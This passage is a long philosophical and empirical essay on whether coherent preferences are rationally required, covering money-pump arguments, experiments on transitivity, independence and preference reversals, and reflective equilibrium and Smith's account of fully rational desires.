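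Thornley also argues that the rule never makes her choose against a preference, as long as her preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. To do that, the rule would have to exclude an option because it was worse than something she gave up earlier, and leave her only with options that were worse still. Everything she could now get would then be worse than what she gave up, but she would have foreseen that and not given it up.

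Before Thornley, Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested that people should keep to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson objects that if the woman has no preference between B and the worse version of A, it is not irrational for her to take either, whatever she planned. This is a fair objection to making the rule a requirement of rationality, but Thornley needs only the weaker claim that a person with gaps can follow the rule without choosing anything she likes less. Mr. S. cannot do this, because if he refuses all three offers he ends up keeping a job he likes less than the alternative, so money pumps are much better evidence against circles than against gaps.

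Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, disputed this with Thornley online. They were interested in whether advanced AI systems will have coherent preferences, but their arguments apply to any agent. Yudkowsky said that when an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle, and the agent wouldn't object. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would object to some of the swaps.

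Yudkowsky also appealed to the complete class theorem. Roughly, it says that an agent's policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. Thornley replied that the theorem assumes complete preferences and so can't show that an agent must have them. Yudkowsky compared this to pointing out that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock, which has no preferences. He asked for an example of incoherent behaviour that didn't leave the agent worse off than it could have been. Thornley described an agent's preferences, but not a series of choices of the kind Yudkowsky wanted.

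The woman's jobs show why such an example is hard to find. Suppose she needs work for two summers and knows that she can choose between A and B in the first, and between B and the better version of A in the second. She takes A in the first summer and B in the second. No complete ranking of the jobs fits these choices, because it would have to put A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as the better version of A.

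If Thornley's rule applies to one job at a time, she has followed it, since neither job she took was worse than one she had turned down. But she could have taken B first and the better version of A second. She would then have had the same two jobs plus the pay rise, which is better on both weightings if the values of the two summers can be added together. To avoid this loss, she has to apply the rule to both summers together. Once she has taken A, she must choose the better version of A over B, as she would if pay had counted most all along.

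Whenever she foresees all the offers and chance plays no part, the rule leads to an overall result that isn't worse than any other she could have had. Some complete ranking will always put that result first. So Yudkowsky is right that an observer could describe her choices within a single series as following a complete ranking.

But the observer couldn't have predicted the ranking. Until she chose, she could just as reasonably have taken B for both summers, and a small pay rise in A wouldn't have settled her choice. In another series of offers, she might choose the other way. Her preferences are still incomplete in a way that affects what she does but doesn't leave her worse off.

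The rule depends on foresight. Suppose the woman gives up the better version of A for B, and then B's employer unexpectedly goes bankrupt. She can now have either A without the pay rise or no job. Both are worse than what she gave up, so the rule would exclude both. She should obviously take A, so the rule needs an exception for surprises. She will have lost the pay rise, but through bad luck that could happen to anyone.

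### What a successful pump proves

As a practical warning, the money pump is not very worrying. Few people offer carefully designed series of trades, and someone who noticed she was losing money could stop. Circular preferences could even have good effects, as Derek Parfit pointed out.

Gustafsson accepts all this, because he isn't claiming that pumps are likely. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. He adds that preferences that would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. He thinks a person's rationality shouldn't depend on luck, such as whether she happens to meet a trader.

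Mr. S. pays because of what he prefers, in a situation where someone with different preferences would keep their money. An eccentric millionaire could fine people for being coherent, but their own choices would not have led them to the loss, so the case against Mr. S.'s preferences does not extend to all preferences.

Arif Ahmed's response to the pump shows how much depends on which reading we adopt. He suggests that people should avoid, where they can, any option that may lead to a result they would not choose from the full list. Mr. S. would never choose to pay for the full professorship from a list that included having it for free. He therefore refuses the first offer, and then accepts the associate professorship. Gustafsson objects that he is still being irrational, because he expects to become an associate professor if he refuses, and would rather pay $25 and be a full professor. Ahmed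 answers that he has at least avoided exploitation. If the trouble with circular preferences is the money they cost, this is a good answer. If the money was only ever evidence of a fault, it isn't. (Gustafsson also describes a pump using gambles that takes money even from people who follow Ahmed's advice.)

Some critics say that money-pump arguments would make even coherent preferences irrational. In one example, a person gets an endless series of offers. Each adds to her money, but if she accepts them all, she must give everything back and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth accepting, even if she has coherent preferences and simply likes money. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept them all, since if she expected to accept all the later ones, she would refuse the first. This seems right, though he only sketches what she should do instead.

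It is also hard to say that Mr. S. is worse off by his own standards. He certainly thinks it worse to be an assistant professor with $75 less, but he also thought each of the three trades an improvement, and it isn't clear why one preference should count against the other three. His preference for more money in the same job is plausibly harder to give up than his views about rank and salary, but the circle alone doesn't show this. The pump also requires him to mind losing the money. As Gustafsson notes, it isn't irrational to give away money one doesn't want.

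### Whether there is reason to be coherent

Even if circular preferences are irrational, Mr. S. could ask why he should care. Niko Kolodny and John Broome have argued about this question for rational requirements in general, such as not having contradictory beliefs or intending the means one believes necessary to one's ends.

Kolodny's *Why be rational?* (2005) argues that there is no general reason to comply with the requirements of rationality. A blog post about his view, also titled *Why Be Rational?* (2005), explains one of his arguments, which concerns "bootstrapping". Rationality requires people to do whatever they believe they have conclusive reason to do. If they also had conclusive reason to be rational, then believing they had conclusive reason to do something would give them conclusive reason to do it. But people make mistakes about their reasons. If someone misreads a letter and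 concludes that he must sell his house, his mistake doesn't give him a reason to sell it.

Broome avoided this by saying that rationality requires only that the man either intend to sell the house or stop believing that he has to. A reason to do one *or* the other isn't a reason to sell. Kolodny (2007) denies that every requirement has this either/or form. He distinguishes requirements on a person's state of mind from requirements on how she should get from one state to another, and argues that some of the second kind can be met in only one way. For example, it would be odd for the man to give up his belief just because he didn't feel like selling.

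Bootstrapping is less of a problem for circular preferences. A reason not to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A all at once is a reason to give up at least one of these preferences, but not a reason to give up any particular one. So even if Kolodny is right about other requirements, there could be a reason to avoid circular preferences. His other objection, that it is unclear what such a reason would be, is more serious here.

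Coherence may be useful because it helps people get what they want. In *Does rationality give us reasons?*, Broome (2005) accepts that people probably ought to have the faculty of rationality because it is useful. But it doesn't follow that they have a reason to do each thing rationality requires, just as the value of a smoke alarm is no reason to leave the house whenever burnt toast sets it off. A habit of avoiding circular preferences may save people money even though many of those circles would never cost them anything.

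Broome (2007) finds no satisfactory argument that a requirement of rationality gives anyone a reason to comply with it. In later work, he holds that such requirements do give reasons, but still has no argument that establishes this. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* defends the view that there are such reasons, at least if facts about reasons are basic and not derived from facts about rationality.

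Kolodny still has to explain why people feel they should correct incoherence. He says the pressure comes from their beliefs about their reasons. The man who thinks he must sell his house feels that he ought to because he thinks he has a reason to sell, not because he sees a reason to be consistent. Bridges, in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that this account fails. Benjamin Kiesewetter finds it unclear what a requirement of rationality would be if nobody needed a reason to comply with it, according to *The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of his book.

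On Kolodny's account, if Mr. S. believes that he has more reason to take each job than the next, and the last than the first, he will feel pressure towards all three in turn, but no pressure to be coherent. He will feel that something has to change only if he also believes that reasons can't run in a circle. In that case, his beliefs about his reasons can't all be true, and he has the same grounds for revising them as for revising any other inconsistent beliefs.

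### Loss and truth

Davidson and colleagues compared the theory of value to logic. Logic gives formal conditions for rational belief, and a theory of value can give them for rational choice. The conditions may be alike, but the arguments for them differ. The accuracy argument is that for any incoherent credences, there are other credences that are closer to the truth however the world turns out. In a money pump, a person with incoherent preferences ends up with something that is worse, by her own preferences, than what she could have had, but this happens only if somebody makes her the right offers.

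Davidson and colleagues give "higher than", applied to mountains, as one example of a relation that obeys the same axioms as rational preference. Someone who believed that one mountain was higher than a second, the second higher than a third, and the third higher than the first would be wrong about at least one pair. He would be wrong even if he never made a bet and didn't care about mountains. Mr. S. is wrong in this way only if there is a fact about which job is better. If there isn't, he has reason to change his circular preferences when they make him lose something he cares about, or when he wants a settled answer about which job to take.

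## What experiments show about human preferences

Mr. S. and his three jobs are a made-up example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* traces doubts about whether real people choose as expected utility theory describes to the mid-twentieth century, and experimenters have since collected many inconsistent answers.

It is harder to say what those answers reveal. A person may have slipped or wavered, and would answer differently if asked again. The form of the question may have influenced her. Or her lasting preferences may be inconsistent. Researchers who ask each question only once, as May did in his experiment with imaginary marriage partners, can't tell these explanations apart.

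### Circles and changes of mind

The best-known test of transitivity is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chance of winning each gamble as the shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but to notice the difference in chances when comparing a with e. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a. The drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar has circular preferences of the same kind.

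He picked eight people who seemed to choose this way in a preliminary session, and had each choose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in. Most of them showed the pattern. Because he had selected them for it, the result is weak evidence of how common such people are.

Tversky's way of identifying preferences also has a problem. Nobody chose the same way all 20 times, so he counted a person as preferring whichever gamble she chose more often. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows how this can go wrong. A student regularly offers his supervisor a choice of two places to meet. She always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day. Over time, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of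 the time. Tversky's method would count her preferences as circular, although each day she ranks the places consistently by distance.

| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

She has an ordinary ranking every day, and the circle appears only when the student adds up the days.

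Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test. Suppose a person has some transitive ranking each time she chooses, though not always the same one. Whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C. It follows that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P is how often she makes each choice. The supervisor passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another supervisor, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time, fails with 1.1. Tversky's method would find nothing wrong with him, since his majority choices don't form a circle.

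Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data along with results from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. The data rarely failed their test, and did so about as often as would be expected by chance alone. They concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals.

This doesn't show that people's preferences are transitive, because someone with stable cyclic preferences who chose against them a third of the time would produce exactly the same figures as the first supervisor. But the test would easily detect someone who followed such a cycle in 90% of her choices, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 is 1.7. Such people seem to be rare, even when researchers choose gambles likely to reveal them.

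*Risky decision making* reports that several later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment did not reproduce his pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals whose majority choices formed circles, as their model of how people compare gambles predicted. The supervisor's case shows that circular majority choices aren't enough to establish circular preferences. But if these people don't have circular preferences, their rankings must change from one choice to the next, so it is unclear which ranking is theirs.

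### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais's choices test independence. In the usual version, the prizes depend on which of 100 tickets comes up.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because an 11% chance is hardly better than a 10% chance and the prize is much smaller. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. In terms of utility, choosing A requires

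0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing),

and choosing D requires the reverse.

Allais offered this as an argument about "the rational man", not as an example of human error or a claim about how people actually behave, as Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox*. Leonard Savage, whose own theory includes a version of independence, violated it when Allais put such choices to him in 1952. After thinking it over, he changed his answer and said he had corrected an error. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, defend his reasoning against one objection, but deny that it entitles behavioural scientists to identify errors in other people's preferences.

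In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage if they heard his argument. They gave 29 people arguments for and against independence, and violations persisted, but the sample was small and the gambles were imaginary. A later experiment repeated the test with 147 people and paid them according to one of their choices. At first, 60 of them broke independence. These 60 then read Savage's argument against their choices, while the other 87 read Allais's argument against theirs. Of the 60, 32 changed their choices to comply with independence, but 33 of the 87 changed theirs to break it. As a result, 61 people broke independence the second time, 50 of them by making the choices Allais defended.

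This is evidence against the view that everyone accepts independence once they understand it, but only weak evidence that people firmly reject it. Nearly half the participants switched sides after reading one short argument, which suggests that many had no settled opinion. Violations also become much less common when the probabilities and prizes are further from the ones Allais used.

### Choosing and pricing

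Sometimes people's answers change with the kind of question. Consider these bets, which have almost the same average value:

- *Safe:* a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1.
- *Risky:* an 11/36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these preference reversals in 1971. Of their 173 participants, 127 reversed every time they chose the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people were careless because nothing was at stake. In 1979 they ran the experiment with real payments, and reversals were at least as common as without them.

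Someone who shows preference reversal seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she prefers the safe bet to the risky one, but values the risky bet at $6 and the safe one at $4. A trader sells her the risky bet for $6, swaps it for the safe one, and buys that back for $4. She has lost $2 and has no bet. In an experiment published in 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made trades like these with participants, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. People seem to learn quickly to avoid such losses, at least when the trades are close together and the loss is obvious. The experiment doesn't show whether they came to see their preferences as irrational or just learned to be careful about naming prices.

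Most reversals probably aren't circular. In the same year, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved circular choices. More often, a person priced the risky bet at, say, $6 but chose $5 over the bet. Her choices were consistent with one another but not with her prices. Naming a price in dollars seems to draw people's attention to the size of the prize.

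If a person ranks bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them, and neither method is clearly the right one, there may be no fact about which bet she preferred before someone asked.

### Spending a budget

Syngjoo Choi and colleagues, in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), looked for circular preferences among 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The cost of putting money into each account changed from one decision to the next. If someone picks division X when she could have had Y with money to spare, and later picks Y when she could have had X with money to spare, no utility function that values more money fits both choices.

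The researchers scored each person by how much her budgets would have to shrink to remove every such conflict. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and the average was about 0.88. People with higher scores tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between them.

These scores suggest that most people are neither perfectly consistent nor close to random. But a low score can come from inattention as easily as from conflicting preferences, and a high score doesn't show good judgement. Someone who always put everything in the same account would be perfectly consistent, even in rounds when that account was more expensive and no more likely to pay.

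### Declining to rank

Most experiments can't detect gaps in a person's ranking of options, because they make people choose. In a 2019 paper, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl had participants choose repeatedly between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, but also let them leave the choice to a random device. As the known odds improve, someone with complete preferences should switch from preferring the unknown odds to preferring the known odds, and should be indifferent at no more than one point. Many participants used the random device over a range of odds. They may have been unable to rank the gambles, though some people simply like to randomise.

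In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say that they couldn't rank two gambles, and paid them according to preferences estimated from their answers. About 40% said this at least once, but not often. These responses were about as common whether or not the probabilities were known, which suggests that people were more unsure of their tastes than of the facts. People's answers became less consistent when they were forced to choose.

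This last result affects how we should read the other experiments, because some of the contradictions they found may really be gaps.

### Letting people correct themselves

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied whether people regard their own violations of an axiom as mistakes. They count a violation as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it once she understood what the axiom and her choices implied. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

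In the first stage, participants saw a series of rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for gambles. The rule for transitivity said, in effect, "If you choose A over B and B over C, we will choose A over C for you." Participants could let each rule choose on their behalf or make the choice themselves. Any decision in the experiment might determine their payment, so they had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with. Besides transitivity and independence, the axioms were:

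- *Stochastic dominance:* choose the gamble that gives the better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- *Irrelevant alternatives:* if you choose A from A, B and C, choose it from A and B.
- *Consistency:* if you choose A over B once, always do so.
- *Branch independence:* if two gambles share a part, replacing it in both with a different shared part doesn't change your choice.

Because some people will agree to any rule an experimenter shows them, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, such as "If you choose A over B and B over C, we will choose C over A." Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

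In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles that the researchers had picked to produce as many violations as possible. Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. The violation rate was 30% among those who had accepted the axiom and 24% among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. The table shows what they did in most cases. In the few others, they did both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

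| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Opposites of the axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they changed their choices, as Savage did, about four times in five, though the split was much closer for stochastic dominance. When the conflict was with the opposite of an axiom, they more often gave up the rule. The result is especially clear for transitivity, which people abandoned in only 5% of conflicts.

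The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Participants did nothing in 31% of their first opportunities to revise and 40% of their last. Some may have been tired, though the difference may also be chance. Changing a choice also may not always correct a mistake. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make. For someone like her, the rule may have settled a question on which she had no firm preference.

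An online version with 500 people makes the result for independence look weaker. Three quarters of them accepted independence and a quarter accepted its opposite. But when their choices broke the rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to give it up. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If independence were obviously correct on reflection, we would expect the more careful reasoners to favour it more than the others did.

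### Two checks on the result

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data from the main experiment. The original analysis treated each decision as independent, although many came from the same person, and it gave most weight to the axioms with the most questions. After correcting for both problems, they examined each axiom separately. For transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, people brought their choices into line with the axiom significantly more often than with its opposite. For the other four axioms, the difference was not significant.

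This means little for two of those four, because participants had only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency and eight with the opposite of branch independence, too few for a useful comparison. The doubt about independence is more serious because the online results point the same way.

Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people, testing only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. It confirmed the original finding, but the effect was smaller. Participants who broke the axiom after accepting it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for violations of the opposite rule. The axiom was accepted by 78% of participants and its opposite by 51%, so at least 29% accepted both. Many of those who accepted both can't have thought hard about what the rules meant.

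They offer two explanations for the difference between axioms. People may reject independence, or they may not notice that they have broken it, because it involves mixtures of gambles that are hard to think about. The explanations have opposite implications for whether people's considered preferences are coherent. In the original experiment, people gave up independence in only 16% of conflicts and did nothing in almost half, which fits confusion at least as well as rejection.

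A more direct challenge comes from Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They suspected that the absurd opposites had made the axioms look better than they would alone, and that the original display hid any good reasons for breaking them. Their main results come from 237 people in Bonn, who saw four axioms without the opposites and gambles like these:

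| Gamble | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two gambles each give a 20% chance of €30. The first also gives a 42% chance of €9, while the second gives only a 38% chance of €9, so stochastic dominance requires choosing the first. But someone who chooses the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30. A person who hates the regret this would cause might reasonably choose the second. In a 1992 experiment with the same structure and smaller prizes, 42% of participants chose the second gamble.

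In Bonn, acceptance ranged from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence, with transitivity at 68%. Everyone could then revise all their decisions, whether or not they had accepted the axiom. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up declining it and still breaking it. Of the 948 combinations of a person and an axiom, 59% involved no violation and about 16% fitted neither description. The remaining 240 comprised 167 intentional violations and 73 mistakes. Intentional violations were more common than mistakes for every axiom except stochastic dominance, where the two were about equally common.

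This probably overstates how often people reject the axioms. Someone who declined a rule because she likes to choose for herself, and then left all her answers alone, counts as breaking it intentionally, because only people who went back and changed something count as having made a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design has the opposite bias, since people who never accepted an axiom had no chance to reject it in the final stage. Neither experiment reliably measures how many people would reject an axiom they fully understood.

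The regret example also raises the problem of how to describe outcomes. The person who takes the second gamble isn't violating stochastic dominance if "nothing, when I could have had €30" is a worse outcome for her than "nothing". As with the mother who wanted to respect the result of a coin toss, whether a choice is inconsistent depends on what we allow the person to care about.

### From gambles to values

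Most of these experiments are about money, and nearly all the participants wanted more of it. Their inconsistencies were usually in how they weighed the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. These results don't show that, say, a person's concern for honesty is inconsistent with her concern for kindness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. If so, a person could care steadily about two things and still have unstable preferences in an unfamiliar choice between them.

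There is a little evidence that people's moral judgements are consistent. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, describe an experiment by Regenwetter and others in which people repeatedly judged which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of cruelty or an act of disloyalty. People's judgements fitted transitive rankings, and most people ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. However, the experiment combined answers about different examples of each kind of wrong. Wasson and colleagues found, in tests on language models, that such averaging can produce a neat ranking that none of the separate sets of answers contains. They also point out that the order and wording of moral questions can change people's answers.

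Some values are hard to study by offering trades, because people object to the offer. In a study published in 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had people read about a hospital administrator who must decide whether to spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide than if he decided quickly, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

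This supports Joseph Raz's observation that people sometimes take offence at the very idea of a comparison, but it doesn't show that they can't make one. Tetlock also found that people objected less to such trades when told that the money would save other lives. The hospital's budget is limited either way, so their objection seems to depend partly on whether the description makes them think about what else the money could do.

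## Whether reflection can remove the inconsistencies

Some participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment changed their choices when they saw that they had broken a rule they accepted. They had only a few gambles to think about. Given enough time, a person could examine everything she values in the same way, and several philosophers have hoped that her values would then be consistent.

### Fitting judgements to principles

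Philosophers call the usual method reflective equilibrium. As Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Nelson Goodman first proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls gave it its name and used it to defend his theory of justice. It works roughly like this:

1. A person starts with her considered judgements, which are the ones she makes calmly and holds steadily.
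2. She looks for principles that would account for them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement disagree, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep.
4. She goes back and forth until the two fit and she no longer wants to change either.

Suppose someone thinks that people should always save as many lives as possible, but also that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They could drop the principle, add an exception to it, or decide that pushing the man would be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls thought that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, so a firm general conviction can count against a judgement about a particular case.

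In 1979, Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version of the method, which uses only judgements and principles, from a wide version, which adds background theories about subjects such as human psychology and how societies work. These theories can independently support or undermine a judgement. For example, if the woman learned that her reluctance to push the man depended on the height of the bridge, she would have a new reason to distrust that reluctance.

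Considered judgements limit which principles a person can reasonably hold, much as observations limit which scientific theories she can hold, but philosophers disagree about what these judgements are evidence of. A moral realist can treat them as fallible evidence about moral facts. An anti-realist thinks that they show only what the person cares about, and that reflection helps her to work this out or make up her mind. When the woman drops a judgement, the realist can therefore say that she has corrected a mistake, while the anti-realist may have to say that she has given something up. Rawls also gave the method a practical purpose, according to *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), to find principles that the members of a society could reliably agree on.

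### A computer model

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) points out that wide reflective equilibrium doesn't pretend to be an algorithm. But Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the narrow version into one. Their model scores a person's principles and judgements on three things:

- *Account:* how closely what the principles imply matches her judgements.
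- *Systematicity:* how few principles she needs for how much they imply.
- *Faithfulness:* how many of her initial judgements she has kept.

The program finds the best-scoring principles for her current judgements, then the best-scoring judgements for those principles, and repeats this until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the score never falls and the process always ends. In one of their examples, the initial judgements contain a hidden contradiction, and the process removes it by dropping the judgement that fits worst with the others.

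Another example is less reassuring. To give it some content, suppose a woman starts with five judgements. Four of them, about cruelty to animals and people, follow from the principle that nobody should cause needless suffering. The fifth is that ancient forests are worth preserving for their own sake, and the principle neither supports this nor counts against it. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.1. Their formulas then give these scores:

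| What she does with the fifth judgement | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Keeps it without a principle behind it | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| Makes it a second principle | 1 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.989 |

She scores best if she stops caring about forests for their own sake, although caring about them never conflicted with anything else she thought. Each option loses the same amount on one measure, so the best option is the one that loses it on the measure with the lowest weight. If faithfulness had been weighted most heavily, she would have kept the judgement. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what the weights should be. They suggest that the weights might be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be up to the person.

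The end point can also depend on chance. In a third example, two mutually exclusive principles each account for three of a person's five judgements, with one judgement in common. They score equally well, so the program picks between them at random. In 500 runs from random starting judgements, 95% ended with the highest score available from that start. The process is therefore fairly reliable by its own standard, but that standard includes the starting judgements, and even with those fixed it doesn't guarantee a single answer.

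Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, asked whether several people using reflective equilibrium would agree. They simulated groups of ten people who considered cases one at a time. When an intuition clashed with someone's principle, they could replace the principle, make it looser or stricter, ignore the intuition, or return to the case later. Nearly all the people who started with different principles also finished with different ones. Even people who started with the same principle and intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order, could finish with different principles, because their early choices limited their later ones.

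Having more intuitions made the groups diverge further. Blackwell and Dubins proved the reverse for credences, which move closer together as people share more observations. Each clash between an intuition and a principle gave the simulated people another choice to make, and nothing ensured that they would choose alike. The model probably exaggerates the problem, since the simulated people cannot reconsider a case they have already classified or discuss cases with each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter themselves suspect that discussion would bring people closer.

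### Whether fitting together is a reason to believe

Levine, in *Selim Berker on moral coherence*, describes Berker's 2015 argument against the idea that when a person reaches an equilibrium, her views are justified because they support one another.

Someone might think that animals have rights, so eating meat is wrong, so farming animals for meat is an atrocity, so animals have rights. Each belief supports the next, in a circle. But if one claim implies another, denying the second implies denying the first. Someone else could therefore think that farming animals for meat is not an atrocity, so eating meat isn't wrong, so animals have no rights, so farming them for meat is not an atrocity. The two sets of beliefs have the same structure, so if that structure alone justified the first set, it would justify the second equally well.

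The argument works best when "supports" means "implies", but moral reasons often support a conclusion without implying it. Having promised to visit a friend supports the conclusion that one ought to go, but if one needn't go after all, perhaps because a child is ill, this hardly suggests that there was no promise. The argument is also aimed at circles of support, and Berker doesn't conclude that coherence is worthless. He thinks what matters is the whole pattern of support among a person's beliefs and experiences.

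A realist can accept all this and say that considered judgements have some credibility of their own, which coherence increases. Two witnesses who agree are more convincing than one, if each is at least slightly reliable and they haven't copied each other. But the realist must explain why moral judgements are reliable at all. Levine notes a difficulty in comparing ethics with science. Anyone can repeat Galileo's experiment, but a man can't find out for himself what it is like to have lived as a woman, so people depend much more on what others tell them in ethics than in science.

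An anti-realist can defend coherence without treating it as a sign of truth, by saying that people who make their values fit together understand better what they want and find it easier to act. This avoids Berker's objection, but it gives her no reason to think that someone with opposite but equally coherent values has gone wrong.

### Smith on what fully rational people would want

Michael Smith hoped to show that such a person would have gone wrong. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that what someone has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) explains that, on Smith's account, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires into a coherent and unified set.

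Smith means that people should follow the advice of their fully rational selves rather than copy them. Someone who has just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash may badly want to hit her opponent with her racket. Her fully rational self would have no such urge and would walk over to shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court at once.

Smith also claimed that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He argued that if reasons depended on whatever desires a person happened to start with, they would be arbitrary, and nothing arbitrary can justify an action. This argument is about the concept of a reason, and it doesn't show that well-informed people would in fact agree. If they wouldn't, Smith's view implies that there are no reasons of the kind people take themselves to have.

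Information removes some conflicts. A person who wants to take a drug for her headache will stop wanting to when she learns that it would make her ill. But the woman who wants to raise a child, and also wants a life in which nobody depends on her, could know everything about both lives and still want both. She can learn from the facts what each life would be like, but not which desire to keep. Smith has to rely on the demand for coherence to settle that.

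*Moral Rationalism and the Normative Status of Desiderative Coherence* (2010) argues that people aren't irrational merely because their desires don't cohere, though coherent desires can be useful and there are sometimes moral reasons to have them. If so, Smith can't use coherence to show that everyone has the same moral reasons. The paper also rejects a comparison with mathematics, where people ought to avoid inconsistency even though they don't test their beliefs by observation. One clear difference is that an inconsistent set of axioms is useless as a guide to what is true, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, while a person with two incompatible desires can still act sensibly on all her others.

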